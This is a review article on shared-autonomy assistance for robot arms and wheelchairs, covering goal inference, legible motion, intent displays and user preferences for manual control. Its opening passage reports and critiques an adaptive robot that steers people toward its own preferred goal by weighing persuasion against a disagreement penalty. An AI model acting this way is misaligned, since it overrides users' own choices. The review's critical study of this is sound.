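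The robot weighs the chance of persuading the person against the penalty for disagreeing. In the experiment it earned 11 points for reaching the goal it treated as best and 10 for reaching the other, and it lost up to 0.32 points for each step of visible disagreement with the user. Four steps of full disagreement would therefore lose it more than the one extra point it could gain from the better goal. The joystick gave the robot information but did not move the arm, so without the penalty the robot would have gone to its own preferred goal every time.

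Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the idea with 51 people, who used a joystick to make a robot arm clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then set the other one as the better goal. One group used a robot that always went to the other bottle, a second used one that followed the person's preference, and a third used the adaptive robot. Everyone did the task three times.

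With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people went to the other bottle at least once, and nine did so on the last trial. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed their preference changed bottles. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always went to the other bottle (p = 0.010). Trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that followed people's preferences, but a real difference could easily go undetected with groups of 16 and 17.

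The experiment shows that a robot can change what people do without losing much of their trust, but not that people ended up with a better goal. The "better" bottle was whichever one they had not chosen. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the extra point existed only in the software, so the reported improvement in team performance is another count of how often people gave in. People also lost little by giving in about which bottle to clear first. They might be less willing when the choice matters to them, as it did to the participant in the feeding study who complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

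The obvious objection to such a robot is that it overrides the person's choice. Its defenders can reply that it yields to anyone who insists, and that a person who picks a grasp that will slip has not really chosen to drop the bottle. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the robot corrects a means to something the person wants, but much less so when making the choice is what matters to the person, as with food.

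The robot also doesn't always yield in time. Some simulated users who never adapted still ended up at the robot's goal. They had started by moving forward, which was compatible with either goal, and by the time the robot inferred that they would not switch, it was so close to its own goal that it kept going. The method assumes that the robot's preferred goal is the best one. When it isn't, the people most willing to follow the robot will suffer most. If there is a good reason to prefer one bottle, such as the weight of the other, telling the person would let them decide.

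### Steering or a sign of failure

People steer an assisted arm partly by pushing against it. If a hedging assistant moves the arm slightly toward the cup on the right, a person who wants the one on the left has to push the other way, and the design relies on their doing so. This is ordinary steering as long as the assistant's belief shifts, its help turns toward the left cup, and the person can ease off. The person in the grasping study who pushed only enough to select an object used the assistance this way.

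Having to keep pushing against the assistance is a bad sign. If the robot's belief stays on the wrong goal, either the evidence is accumulating too slowly or the right goal is missing from the list. If the belief is right and the person still pushes, the problem is more likely to be the route, the speed or the robot's share of control. The angle between the user's and robot's commands can be the same in both cases, so that angle alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The person may also only be making the final adjustments that any grasp requires.

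None of these studies establishes how many seconds of opposition, or what angle, should count as a failure. Completion time is not enough to decide this, since the person who opposed the hedged help still finished faster with it than with blending. People may also stop pushing because it does no good, as many players did under full assistance in the bubble game, so less opposition is an improvement only if people still get what they want.

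## Showing users what the assistant thinks they want

People often push against a robot arm without knowing which goal it has inferred. If two cups lie in similar directions, the arm's first movements look much the same whichever cup the software has inferred. Liu and colleagues identify two resulting problems. People keep steering when the guess is right because they can't tell that they could stop. They notice a wrong guess only after the arm has clearly turned away from what they want, when correcting it takes more steering.

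An assistant can reveal its guess about which object a person wants through the way it moves or through a separate display, such as a box around the object on a screen. Either way, the person may learn the guess and still not know how the robot arm will reach the object.

### Legible and predictable motion

Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can tell from an assistant's behaviour which goal it is pursuing. Predictability is how well a movement matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa drew this distinction for robot motion in 2013 and expressed both ideas mathematically. People expect efficient movement, so the most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest cost, for instance the shortest. Legibility reverses the reasoning, from the movement to the goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion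 with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates their score as

legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Both integrals run over the whole movement. P(g* | path up to t) is the probability an observer would give to the robot's actual goal, g*, after watching until time t. The weight f(t) is larger early on, so a path scores well if the observer identifies the goal soon. A score of 1 would mean the observer was certain of the right goal throughout.

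The score needs a model of the observer, and theirs resembles the model that assistants apply to users. A goal becomes less likely the more of a detour the path would be on the way to it:

P(g | path so far) ∝ exp(−β × extra length if the goal is g)

The extra length is the distance travelled plus the distance left to g, minus the direct distance from the start to g. Return to the hand at (0, 0) with cups at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and suppose the robot is heading for the left cup. With β = 5, these are the observer's odds after the first half unit of movement, and the length of the whole path if the hand then goes straight to the cup:

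| First half unit | Odds for the left cup | Total path length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at the left cup | 3.3 to 1 | 2.24 |
| Diagonally left, at 45 degrees | 6.1 to 1 | 2.27 |
| Directly sideways to the left | 9.0 to 1 | 2.56 |

Mild exaggeration nearly doubles the odds and makes the path less than 2 percent longer. Going directly sideways raises the odds further but makes the path 15 percent longer, and someone who already knew the goal would find it a strange way to start.

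A movement can also reveal its goal and still be hard to predict. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) gives abrupt replanning and jitter as examples. People using an assistive arm already know what they want. They need legible movement to check whether the assistant has inferred it, and predictable movement to anticipate what the arm will do next.

### Assistance that exaggerates

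Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, had already extended this mathematics to assistive teleoperation. The assistant that Liu and colleagues described in June 2026 applies a similar idea 30 times a second. It cannot plan a whole legible path in advance, because the user may push in any direction at any time. Instead it considers full-speed movements in a cone of directions around the direct route, and picks the movement a with the highest value of

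λ × L(a) − (distance left to the inferred goal after a)

L(a) measures how clearly a movement indicates the inferred goal rather than the most likely alternative. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary assistance, and a larger λ makes the movement more exaggerated.

While the user steers, the robot's share of control, α, starts at 0.4. It rises toward 0.8 as the belief in one goal climbs above 0.6 and the arm gets closer to that goal. If the user lets go, the robot takes over completely. This rule gives the exaggerated motion most weight near the goal, whereas the 2013 score is higher for motion that reveals the goal early, when a user could correct a mistake with the least effort.

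In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two goals on a screen. The directions to the goals differed by only about 2 degrees from the starting point. Halfway through 15 of the trials, the program paused so people could say whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. They rated the robot out of 10 in three further trials, one with each setting.

| λ | Said the robot understood | Named the inferred goal correctly | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
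|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people named the inferred goal correctly only slightly more than half the time. The strongest exaggeration made the motion more intuitive but did not improve collaboration, and some participants found it too assertive. A person who says the robot understood is right only if it had inferred their goal. Legible motion may also have made the robot more likely to infer the right goal, by prompting people to correct a wrong guess before the pause.

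Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Each had five trials with λ = 0 and five with λ = 1, in random order, without knowing how they differed. Legible motion raised intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Average joystick input fell by 27 percent, but trials took 12 percent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). A longer trial lowers the average even if the person steers just as much in total. Multiplying the average input by the time suggests that total input fell by about 18 percent.

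Liu and colleagues argue that people would accept an extra second for less work and more certainty, and the ratings are consistent with this. But ordinary assistance is especially hard to read in both layouts. When two objects lie in clearly different directions, the direct route already reveals the goal, so exaggeration helps less. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier method that learned legible motion from data for not accounting for how ambiguous the scene was and for requiring someone to tune the strength of the exaggeration by hand.

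### Boxes on a screen and voices in headphones

Belsare and colleagues, also in June 2026, left the arm's motion alone and tested ways of communicating the guess directly. They recruited 25 people from a university campus, with an average age of 28. Each steered an arm with a game controller while the software inferred their goal from the joystick and a camera on the arm. They used direct teleoperation, silent assistance, and the same assistance with each of four displays:

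- a tablet showing a box around the most likely object
- a tablet showing boxes around all candidates, with labels, confidence scores and colours from red to green
- a voice in headphones naming the inferred object whenever the guess changed
- a voice giving the confidence for every candidate above 40 percent

After each grasp, the displays switched to showing where the person might want to put the object. In the shelving task, people put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they took a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can in a set order from a cluttered group of six objects and placed them in recycling bins.

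The researchers measured agreement as the share of time the inferred goal matched the one the task called for. In both tasks, all four displays produced significantly more agreement and significantly fewer switches in the inferred goal than silent assistance did. The four displays did not differ significantly on either measure, so there is no sign that people needed to see the assistant's whole belief.

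The effect on trust was less clear. In the sorting task, the single box raised trust from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, the only significant increase after correction for multiple comparisons. In the shelving task, it raised trust from 4.40 to 5.28, which was not significant. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task, but the single box's increases of 0.96 and 0.88 are too similar to support that conclusion for this display. Participants did say visual displays helped them understand the robot's plan better than spoken ones, and that they trusted the robot more when it used visual displays (p = 0.001 for each).

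After each task, they chose the version they preferred:

| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 1 | 2 |
| Silent assistance | 2 | 1 |
| Single box | 6 | 12 |
| All boxes with confidence | 13 | 4 |
| Spoken name | 3 | 4 |
| Spoken confidences | 0 | 2 |

The researchers attribute the shift toward the single box to clutter, since extra labels are harder to use when there are many objects. This explanation is plausible, though the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the set order in the sorting task.

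None of the study's seven hypotheses concerned workload, so the evidence on it comes from participants' comments. One participant liked seeing the confidence scores while shelving but ignored them while sorting. Another found the spoken confidences "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all." Users can choose when to look at a screen, but spoken updates continue while they steer and become more frequent when the assistant's guess keeps changing.

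### Why a display can improve the guess

The inference model was the same with and without the displays, but it relied partly on joystick input, and people steer differently when they can see the goal it inferred.

Someone who wants the cup on the right might begin by pushing straight ahead from (0, 0). A person who wants the left cup is equally likely to make that push, so the software's belief does not change. If a screen shows the software's guess as a box around the left cup, the person can respond with a more informative push. Under the cosine model used earlier, with β = 5, a push straight at the right cup is 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants that cup as from someone who wants the left one. For a push directly to the right, the ratio is about 87. The person can therefore make their goal clearer to the software by exaggerating the push, as a legible arm does with its own motion.

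When the box is around the correct cup, the person has less reason to make small corrections that the software might treat as a change of goal, so there would be fewer switches. Belsare and colleagues did not use this exact model, but the same reasoning applies to any software that treats steering as evidence.

These results complicate the distinction between inference errors and interaction-design errors, because the displays changed only the interface but still prevented some inference errors.

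### Showing the route as well as the goal

An earlier experiment, reported in Brooks and Szafir's *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), found that showing the goal was not enough. Its 27 participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view of the room, and used a robot arm to grasp four objects from a table. One group saw no information about the assistance. A second saw a sphere around an object once its probability of being the goal reached 50 percent. A third saw the sphere and a series of virtual grippers marking the assistant's planned path.

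All participants started with direct teleoperation and then used three assistants in random order, with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.99. The researchers measured the proportion of time during each successful grasp when the user gave no commands, which they treated as a sign that the user accepted the help.

| Display | Movement without user commands | Predictability, out of 5 | Usability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
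| None | 32.7% | 2.22 | 63.1 |
| Goal | 38.8% | 2.26 | 64.7 |
| Goal and path | 58.2% | 3.15 | 77.0 |

Compared with no display, showing both the goal and the path significantly increased the time users went without giving commands and their predictability ratings. Showing only the goal did not significantly increase either. Usability scores did not differ significantly. A person who knows that the assistant has identified the right houseplant may still want to intervene when the arm moves away from it, unless they can see that the detour is part of the plan.

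Each person saw only one kind of display, so the comparisons are between small groups, and the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the sphere alone. The path ended at the object, so it also revealed the goal. No group saw the path without the sphere, so it is unclear how much the sphere contributed.

The 2020 and 2026 results are compatible because they concern different behaviors, letting go of the controls and steering in a way that improves the guess. A box or sphere may be enough to help someone correct a wrong guess, but handing over control also requires some confidence in the route.

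Other early displays explained the behavior of wheelchairs that steered around obstacles but did not infer the driver's goal. In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance* (2018), Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris split 16 able-bodied people into two groups and had them drive the same course four times. Both groups wore headsets, but only one saw graphics, which the researchers turned off for the last round. That group was slower on average in all four rounds, so distraction by the graphics cannot be the whole explanation. The groups may have differed in skill, or the graphics may have slowed that group's learning.

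One graphic showed the driver's command as a green arrow and the software's adjusted version as a red one. Many drivers didn't know whether they should match the red arrow. Others rarely noticed the path and obstacle markers on the floor, because the headset covered only a small part of their view. They rated these markers 2.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for a rear-view camera image. The camera image gave them information they needed for driving anyway, and they turned their heads less when reversing.

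A later version did better. Zolotas and Demiris (2020), in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, found that a headset display helped people recover faster when the wheelchair behaved unexpectedly.

### When showing the guess causes problems

Liu and colleagues favour legible motion over displays because a display needs extra hardware and divides the user's attention. The 2018 wheelchair study and the complaints about spoken confidences support this view. In *Motion Polytopes in Virtual Reality for Shared Control in Remote Manipulation Applications*, Zolotas, Wonsick and colleagues (2021) also warn that a careless interface could show an operator dozens of variables at once. But 19 of the 25 participants in Belsare and colleagues' study preferred a simple visual display for shelving, and 16 did for sorting. None of these studies compares a display with legible motion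 on the same task.

Exaggerated motion can also look like a mistake. An arm that swings wide of the left cup may seem to be heading for something beyond it. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far their robot could depart from the motion people expected. Exaggeration within that limit made the goal easier to identify, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident about the goal.

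In shared autonomy, a user who wants a straighter path may push against the robot's exaggerated swing, and the software can misread this as a change of goal. The user also sees the combined motion of both commands, while L(a) describes only the robot's command. Joystick input fell on the real arm, which suggests that users did not often push against the swing there, at least when the exaggeration was mild.

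The harder case is an assistant that is confident but wrong. Suppose the person wants the cup on the right and the robot has inferred the one on the left. A step straight toward the left cup also brings the hand closer to the right one, but an exaggerated step sideways to the left takes it farther away. The exaggerated movement reveals the error sooner but leaves the person with more to undo. A display can reveal the same error before the arm moves.

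Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the assistant is confident in a wrong guess, but they acknowledge that strong, legible assistance could make such a guess harder to ignore. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends making motion more predictable as uncertainty increases and giving cues about the next action. This would limit exaggerated motion when the assistant is unsure, but would not help when it is certain of the wrong goal.

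Even when people notice a mistake, their corrections may not be useful. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that legible motion can lead people to give more informative feedback, but describes its effects on the nature and quality of that feedback as largely unexplored.

### A way to change the guess

In Belsare and colleagues' study, people could see or hear the assistant's guess but could change it only by steering. This works when a few distinctive pushes can shift the assistant's belief. If earlier evidence has pushed the odds to a million to one in favor of the wrong goal, a display shows the person that the assistant is still wrong but doesn't reduce the number of commands needed to correct it. If the person wants a spoon and the assistant's list of possible goals contains only cups, the guess will move between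 the cups and never reach the spoon.

A button for rejecting the guess would deal with the first problem directly. Suppose the software assigns a probability of 0.90 to the left cup, 0.06 to the right cup and 0.04 to a bowl. If the person rejects the left cup, its probability drops to zero, and those of the right cup and the bowl rise to 0.60 and 0.40. Making the same correction without the button might take many pushes. In the spoon example, rejecting every listed object would at least tell the software to stop helping toward them.

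CASPER asks before taking over, so the user can refuse, but its frequent wrong guesses made the questions annoying. An assistant could also let people edit its plan. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues designed a headset interface that shows the robot arm's intended motion over the real scene and lets the user adjust the arm's target position. This could help with the failure in the feeding study, where the assistant had chosen the right bite but the camera had placed it slightly off, so the user needed to correct the position rather than reject the bite.

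A rejection can be ambiguous, because someone may press the button when the object is right but the route is wrong. An interface could offer separate controls for the two, but extra controls burden people who already have difficulty using the joystick. Letting people select the object themselves would remove the need to infer it, but with inference they have to act only when the guess is wrong, provided they learn about it in time. If they learn about it only after the action, as when a language-model agent mentions an assumption once it has finished, they have to undo the result.

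## Preferring manual control when help is faster or easier

Some people prefer to steer even when an assistant infers the right goal, shows it to them and gets there sooner than they would alone. In some experiments, some participants rated an arrangement with more control above one that was faster or took less work, or chose it instead. This evidence does not show that users in general have this preference, as authors sometimes claim.

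The experiments measure four different things: stated preference, satisfaction, sense of agency, and actual choice. A stated preference is the version a person liked best after trying at least two, while satisfaction is a rating of one version. Sense of agency is how much in control a person feels, and it can be strong even when the person wishes the machine would do more. Actual choice is how much help people select when they can set the amount themselves. These measures can conflict. In the feeding study, people felt less in control with hedging than with blending but ranked hedging higher.

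### Three weeks with a robot arm

Several later papers base the claim on a study of ten people with spinal cord injuries, most of whom could not pick up any of the test objects unaided. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues described the study in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), and Kim, Knudsen and colleagues gave the final results in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012).

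The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. People in the manual group controlled the position and angle of the gripper themselves. People in the automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm grasped it. Everyone had one session a week for three weeks, fetching six objects from two shelves, one at countertop height and one near the floor.

The automatic mode took significantly less effort. The 2010 paper also reported that it was faster, but the 2012 account reports that times were comparable by the end and that manual users had improved markedly with practice. Participants then completed a questionnaire on how the arm affected their sense of competence, adaptability and self-esteem, scored from −3 to +3. The automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19.

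Both groups were very positive, and their scores differed very little. If each group had five people, a 95 percent confidence interval for the manual group's advantage runs from about −0.6 to 1.0. The automatic group scored higher on self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70), though we would expect it to score lower if automation had hurt people's pride. The study found that less effort did not bring more satisfaction, but it could not show that people preferred manual control, because each person used only one mode.

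Later papers have reported more than this. Dragan and Srinivasa wrote in 2012 that the study showed users preferring a manual mode. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues wrote in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) that it found "significantly higher satisfaction" in the manual group. The closest support for these claims is in the exit interviews, where people said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but were also satisfied with being in charge in the manual mode.

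Users clicked on the object they wanted, so the robot did not have to infer their goal. A wrong guess about the goal therefore cannot explain why satisfaction did not rise.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Researchers measure the sense of agency either explicitly, with questionnaires, or implicitly. The best-known implicit method relies on intentional binding, people's tendency to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, note that recent work questions whether implicit measures predict how people experience a system.

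Collier and colleagues (2025) used a four-item questionnaire with items such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Their 24 participants steered an arm to a small can with the robot's share of control, α, set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In this known-goal condition, the robot was given the goal. People kept some control even at α = 1, because α affected only the arm's direction. The joystick still set the speed, and the arm normally stopped when the person let go.

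Scores on all four items fell as α rose. Longer paths also went with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52), which the researchers read as a possible trade-off between agency and performance. However, more assistance (higher α) both shortens the path and lowers the agency score, so the two would be correlated even if path length had no effect on how people felt. In some trials with high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person still gave an agency score above neutral.

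The comparator model suggests how that can happen. According to this theory, people compare the outcome they expected from an action with the outcome they got, and feel less agency when the two differ noticeably. Suppose the person and the robot push in directions 60 degrees apart. The arm then moves in a direction 30 degrees off the person's command at α = 0.5 and 60 degrees off at α = 1. If both push the same way, the arm follows the person's command at any α. The theory therefore implies that strong help reduces people's sense of agency only slightly as long as the robot moves as they would have.

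People's sense of agency also seems to depend on who decided what the robot should do. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. Their statistical model estimated the sense of agency, on a five-point scale, at 3.4 for a robot the user steers, 2.5 for an autonomous robot the user has taught, and 1.5 for one that follows the manufacturer's program. The participants were all under 35, and they rated descriptions instead of using the robots, so the figures reflect how much agency they expected to feel.

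### A dial that starts at one half

After the questionnaire, Collier and colleagues gave the same people a dial that set α anywhere from 0 to 1. Each person grasped a thin bottle and a golf ball on a tee four times each, and could turn the dial before or during a trial. The researchers told participants that time did not matter.

The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 percent of the 192 trials, near 1 in 20.3 percent, and at 0 in 4.7 percent. People chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, although they had less reason than usual to want speed. Each person had eight trials, so as few as two people could account for all nine trials at 0.

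The middle setting is harder to interpret because the dial started at 0.5 in every trial. Someone who left it there may have wanted an equal share, or may not have cared enough to change it. The starting value may also have looked like a recommendation. Turning the dial while steering takes attention, and in two thirds of the trials the setting never changed after the trial began. Only 15.6 percent of trials included a change large enough for people to notice, based on an earlier test that put the threshold at about 0.2.

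Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the default may have biased the result. Starting the dial at a random value would help to separate the default's influence from a preference for the middle setting. If people who started at 0.2 and at 0.8 both moved toward 0.5, that would show a preference for it, and if they stayed where they were, the default would explain most of the original result. The default is less of a problem for the settings at the ends, because people had to turn the dial to reach them.

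Direct teleoperation gave people the strongest sense of agency in one half of the study, but they rarely chose it in the other half, when they had the dial. A drop in the agency score is therefore weak evidence that people would turn down the help.

### People tuning their own assistance

An earlier experiment let people adjust the help without being timed. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, recruited 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Participants first tried direct teleoperation and three preset levels of assistance. They then asked for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied. An operator carried out these requests by changing the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it reached its maximum, and the maximum itself.

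Each person did this for two tasks, reaching to grasp a mug or box and reaching to scoop from one of two bowls, for 34 rounds of tuning in total. In seven rounds, people were at least one standard error slower with their chosen setting than with the maximum preset. In 14 rounds, they needed more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues concluded that people were not tuning only for speed or effort, since the participants had tried a setting that did better on both.

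The seven slower rounds are weak evidence for this. Each setting had about three trials, so even if two settings were equally fast, chance would put roughly one round in six past that margin, or about six of the 34. The 14 rounds with extra mode switches are better evidence if the same margin applied to them, but the paper is unclear on this.

The change between tasks is more informative. Participants began the second task with the assistance setting they had chosen in the first. The 13 uninjured participants then reduced the assistance on average (p = 0.006) and performed worse. The four injured participants increased it (p = 0.020) and became faster, with fewer mode switches. So some participants did give up performance for control, but they were not the intended users of such arms. Four people are too few to show how injured users in general would behave.

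This system also had to infer the goal, unlike the one with the dial. Participants rated its accuracy at 5.1 out of 7 on average, but ratings varied widely. Some participants may have rejected the help because the system inferred the wrong goal, not because they preferred manual control.

### Preferring the method that felt harder

A study can show that someone prefers control over ease only if it asks the same person which method was easier and which they would choose. *HI-DWA* (Kalliokoski, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022) did this with a simulated telepresence robot, which carries a camera through a remote building for its user. The robot always drove to the same meeting room, so its goal was known. The 32 participants wore headsets and steered it around potholes and traffic cones that its sensors could not detect.

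With switching, the robot drove itself until the person pressed a button and took over completely. With shared control, the robot kept driving while the person's steering changed its route. Shared control was faster, averaging 172 seconds compared with 187 for switching, and 22 people found it easier. Even so, 16 people preferred shared control and 16 preferred switching.

All 16 people who preferred shared control also found it easier. Of the 16 who preferred switching, the method with full manual control, six found shared control easier, so they preferred the method they found harder. If such mismatches were random and equally likely in either direction, the chance of all six going the same way would be 1 in 32.

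Ten of the 16 who preferred switching mentioned control as a reason. One said that with shared control it "felt like a constant struggle." They wanted control partly because taking over let them stop the robot, which shared control did not. With switching, the robot still drove itself most of the way, so they were not choosing full manual control. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a later comparison of the two methods, found no significant difference in efficiency or effort. People who preferred switching again often cited control, along with simplicity.

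The clearest individual case is in *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the system that Fu and colleagues later tested against their own. A 40-year-old man with quadriplegia and long experience of controlling robots tried direct teleoperation and three kinds of assistance. In simulation, assistance cut his times by 16.9 percent and raised his success rate, and he rated two of the three kinds as less demanding than teleoperation, but he still ranked teleoperation first. He also ranked it first with a real arm, where assistance was 15.5 percent faster but he found all three kinds more demanding. He therefore preferred control over both speed and ease only in simulation.

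### Rival explanations

Another possible explanation for these results, besides a wish for control, is that manual control is good enough when the task is easy. Dragan and Srinivasa used task difficulty to reconcile the spinal-cord-injury study with one that had found the opposite. In *Assisted Teleoperation Strategies for Aggressively Controlling a Robot Arm with 2D Input* (You and Hauser, 2011), 22 novices used a mouse to move a simulated arm through clutter, each with one of five control strategies. The strategy with the most assistance, a motion planner, finished tasks twice as fast as any other and received high ratings for safety, cooperativeness and overall satisfaction. People whose software avoided obstacles for them felt less in control than people with the simpler strategies, but those who used the planner were still highly satisfied.

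Dragan and Srinivasa's eight students fit the explanation, since they split over aggressive help on easy tasks and all favoured it on hard ones when the robot had the right target. The explanation is less secure for the two earlier studies, which also differed in their participants, controls and robots. The low shelf was also hard for the manual group, who took significantly longer there than at the high one. People's preference seems to depend on how much the help saves. By the end of the three weeks, the automatic mode saved effort but little time, while You and Hauser's planner halved the time.

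The results from able-bodied people in Zhou and colleagues' study are consistent with this. On a real robot arm, the 13 participants succeeded 34.5 percent of the time by teleoperation and 64 to 77 percent with assistance. None of them ranked teleoperation first, although with a sample this small, up to 25 percent of able-bodied people might still do so. The expert rated the workload of teleoperation at 27.5 out of 100, about half their average of 53.8. He found teleoperation much easier than they did, so he had less to gain from assistance.

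That difference could also come from practice. The expert had years of experience with other interfaces but no training with the assistance, and he did not know which version was running in each trial. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more familiarity might change his view. In *AssistDLO* (Güler, Manschitz and colleagues, 2026), 12 novices and 10 people experienced with virtual-reality teleoperation used two robot arms to untangle knots. Gripper guidance raised the novices' success rate from 71 to 88 percent, and they favoured it. The experienced group preferred a different kind of help, a display that showed the rope's shape in three dimensions and left all the movement to them.

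Experience is associated with wanting more control, but the reason is unclear. Practice at manual control makes help less valuable, while practice with the assistance could make people more willing to accept it. The uninjured people in Gopinath and colleagues' study asked for less help in their second task even though they performed worse on it, so improved skill alone does not explain their choice.

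People may also dislike being surprised by the arm more than they dislike losing control, which would fit the comparator model. Goldau and colleagues tested an arm with 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair. Smart glasses showed an arrow for each movement the software suggested, but participants were often unsure what the arm would do if they followed the suggestion, and some came to distrust the suggestions. When asked how much automation they wanted from 0 to 10, participants most often chose 5, and none chose the highest levels. They said they rejected full automation because they wanted independence from technical devices, not because of surprise.

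Surprise may not be the whole explanation. In the telepresence study, a green line on the floor showed the robot's planned path, but six people still preferred the method they found harder. This was not a full test, because the line did not show how the robot would combine its path with their steering, and they may have been unable to predict that.

The last explanation is that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. Kim and colleagues found that people in the automatic group who needed more clicks were less satisfied (r = −0.90). In the manual group, the number of commands was only weakly related to satisfaction (r = −0.30). They concluded that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than in the machine's. This is plausible and would explain why some of Dragan and Srinivasa's students stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing it make a mistake.

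With five people in each group, chance could easily produce the difference between correlations of −0.90 and −0.30 (p is about 0.25), so the result doesn't establish that the groups differ. Satisfaction also varied little within the manual group, which leaves little variation for any measure of performance to predict. A proper test would give both groups the same number of failures and compare how far their ratings fell.

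### When the preference appears

People seem most likely to choose manual control when they can already do the task by hand and the help saves them little. This was true of the expert with quadriplegia and the students on easy tasks. When manual control fails most of the time, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' able-bodied participants, the preference for it nearly disappears.

The way the system divides control also matters. On the real arm, the version with the most first-place votes (6 of 13) let the robot work alone until the person touched the controls, and then gave the person full control. Switching worked in much the same way in the telepresence study. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, the favourite with 7 of 14 votes was a blend whose α depended on the angle θ between the two commands:

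α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

α is about 0.998 when the person and robot agree completely and about 0.002 when they push in opposite directions, so the person has almost full control when they object. An ordinary blend with α fixed at 0.5 did no better than teleoperation in that simulation, where one task required people to push against the robot for a long time. Many people who say they want control may therefore be content to let a robot do most of the work, as long as it gives way when they steer.

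The preference may also depend on the stakes. Yang and colleagues' participants mostly wanted a robot to water plants or fetch the mail autonomously, but wanted to steer it themselves when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Disability does not predict in any simple way how much help people want. Gopinath and colleagues' injured participants asked for more help, the expert with quadriplegia wanted none, and the wheelchair users at the trade fair mostly wanted something in between. None of these studies gave the same people weeks of practice with both manual control and assistance, so it is unknown how many would still choose to steer once they were used to the help.

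## Help with tasks people want to do themselves

An assistant can correctly infer a person's goal and still be wrong to assume that they want the assistant to achieve it for them. If someone is making soup because they enjoy cooking, a robot that finishes it takes away that enjoyment. This failure is unwanted delegation. It differs from cases where people want finer control and object to how the assistant does the task, such as its route or speed. Those people would be satisfied if the assistant did everything exactly as they would have, but someone who wants to do the task themselves would still object.

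The person cooking for pleasure wants to do the task themselves. *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (Ajaykumar and Huang, 2023) describes a similar case from interviews with 11 older adults in their homes. One man did not want a robot to feed his dog because he talks to the dog as he does it and "it's our social thing." He would miss the conversation even if the robot did the job well. People can also refuse help with tasks they don't enjoy. One woman did not want help with bathing because her husband used to help her and she did not want the memories.

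Practising a skill fits the definition less neatly. Suppose someone is learning to steer a robot arm and practises by reaching for one of two cups. An assistant that takes the arm to the right cup has identified the immediate outcome, but the person wants to be able to steer, so the assistant arguably has the wrong goal. Some help may still be welcome if it helps the person learn. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) suggests that someone might want detailed guidance while learning and only occasional reminders later.

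When someone wants help with only one step of a task, the definition has to apply to each step separately. Some of the older adults did not want a robot to do tasks that required high-level decisions, such as cooking, but would let it chop vegetables if it did not choose the ingredients. A robot that inferred they wanted dinner and cooked it would be right about the outcome but wrong about most of the steps. These people may have wanted only to decide what to eat, not to do the cooking, in which case a robot that followed their recipe might satisfy them.

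### Choices during a robot-fed meal

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested how many decisions people wanted to leave to a feeding robot. In a laboratory, a robotic arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In the first study, each person named a fruit and the robot decided everything else. The researchers varied the robot's speed and whether people used a voice or web interface.

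The second study varied whether the person or the robot made each of three choices. In the low-autonomy mode, the person chose whether the fork went in vertically or at a tilt, when the robot brought the food over, and which of two angles it arrived at. In each of three other modes, the robot made one of these choices. People tried each of those three modes once without a mistake and once with a deliberate mistake, from which the robot recovered.

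The researchers found no significant differences between the modes in how much control people felt they had, how much effort they reported or how willing they were to use the robot daily. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the same modes, and their ratings did not differ significantly between modes either.

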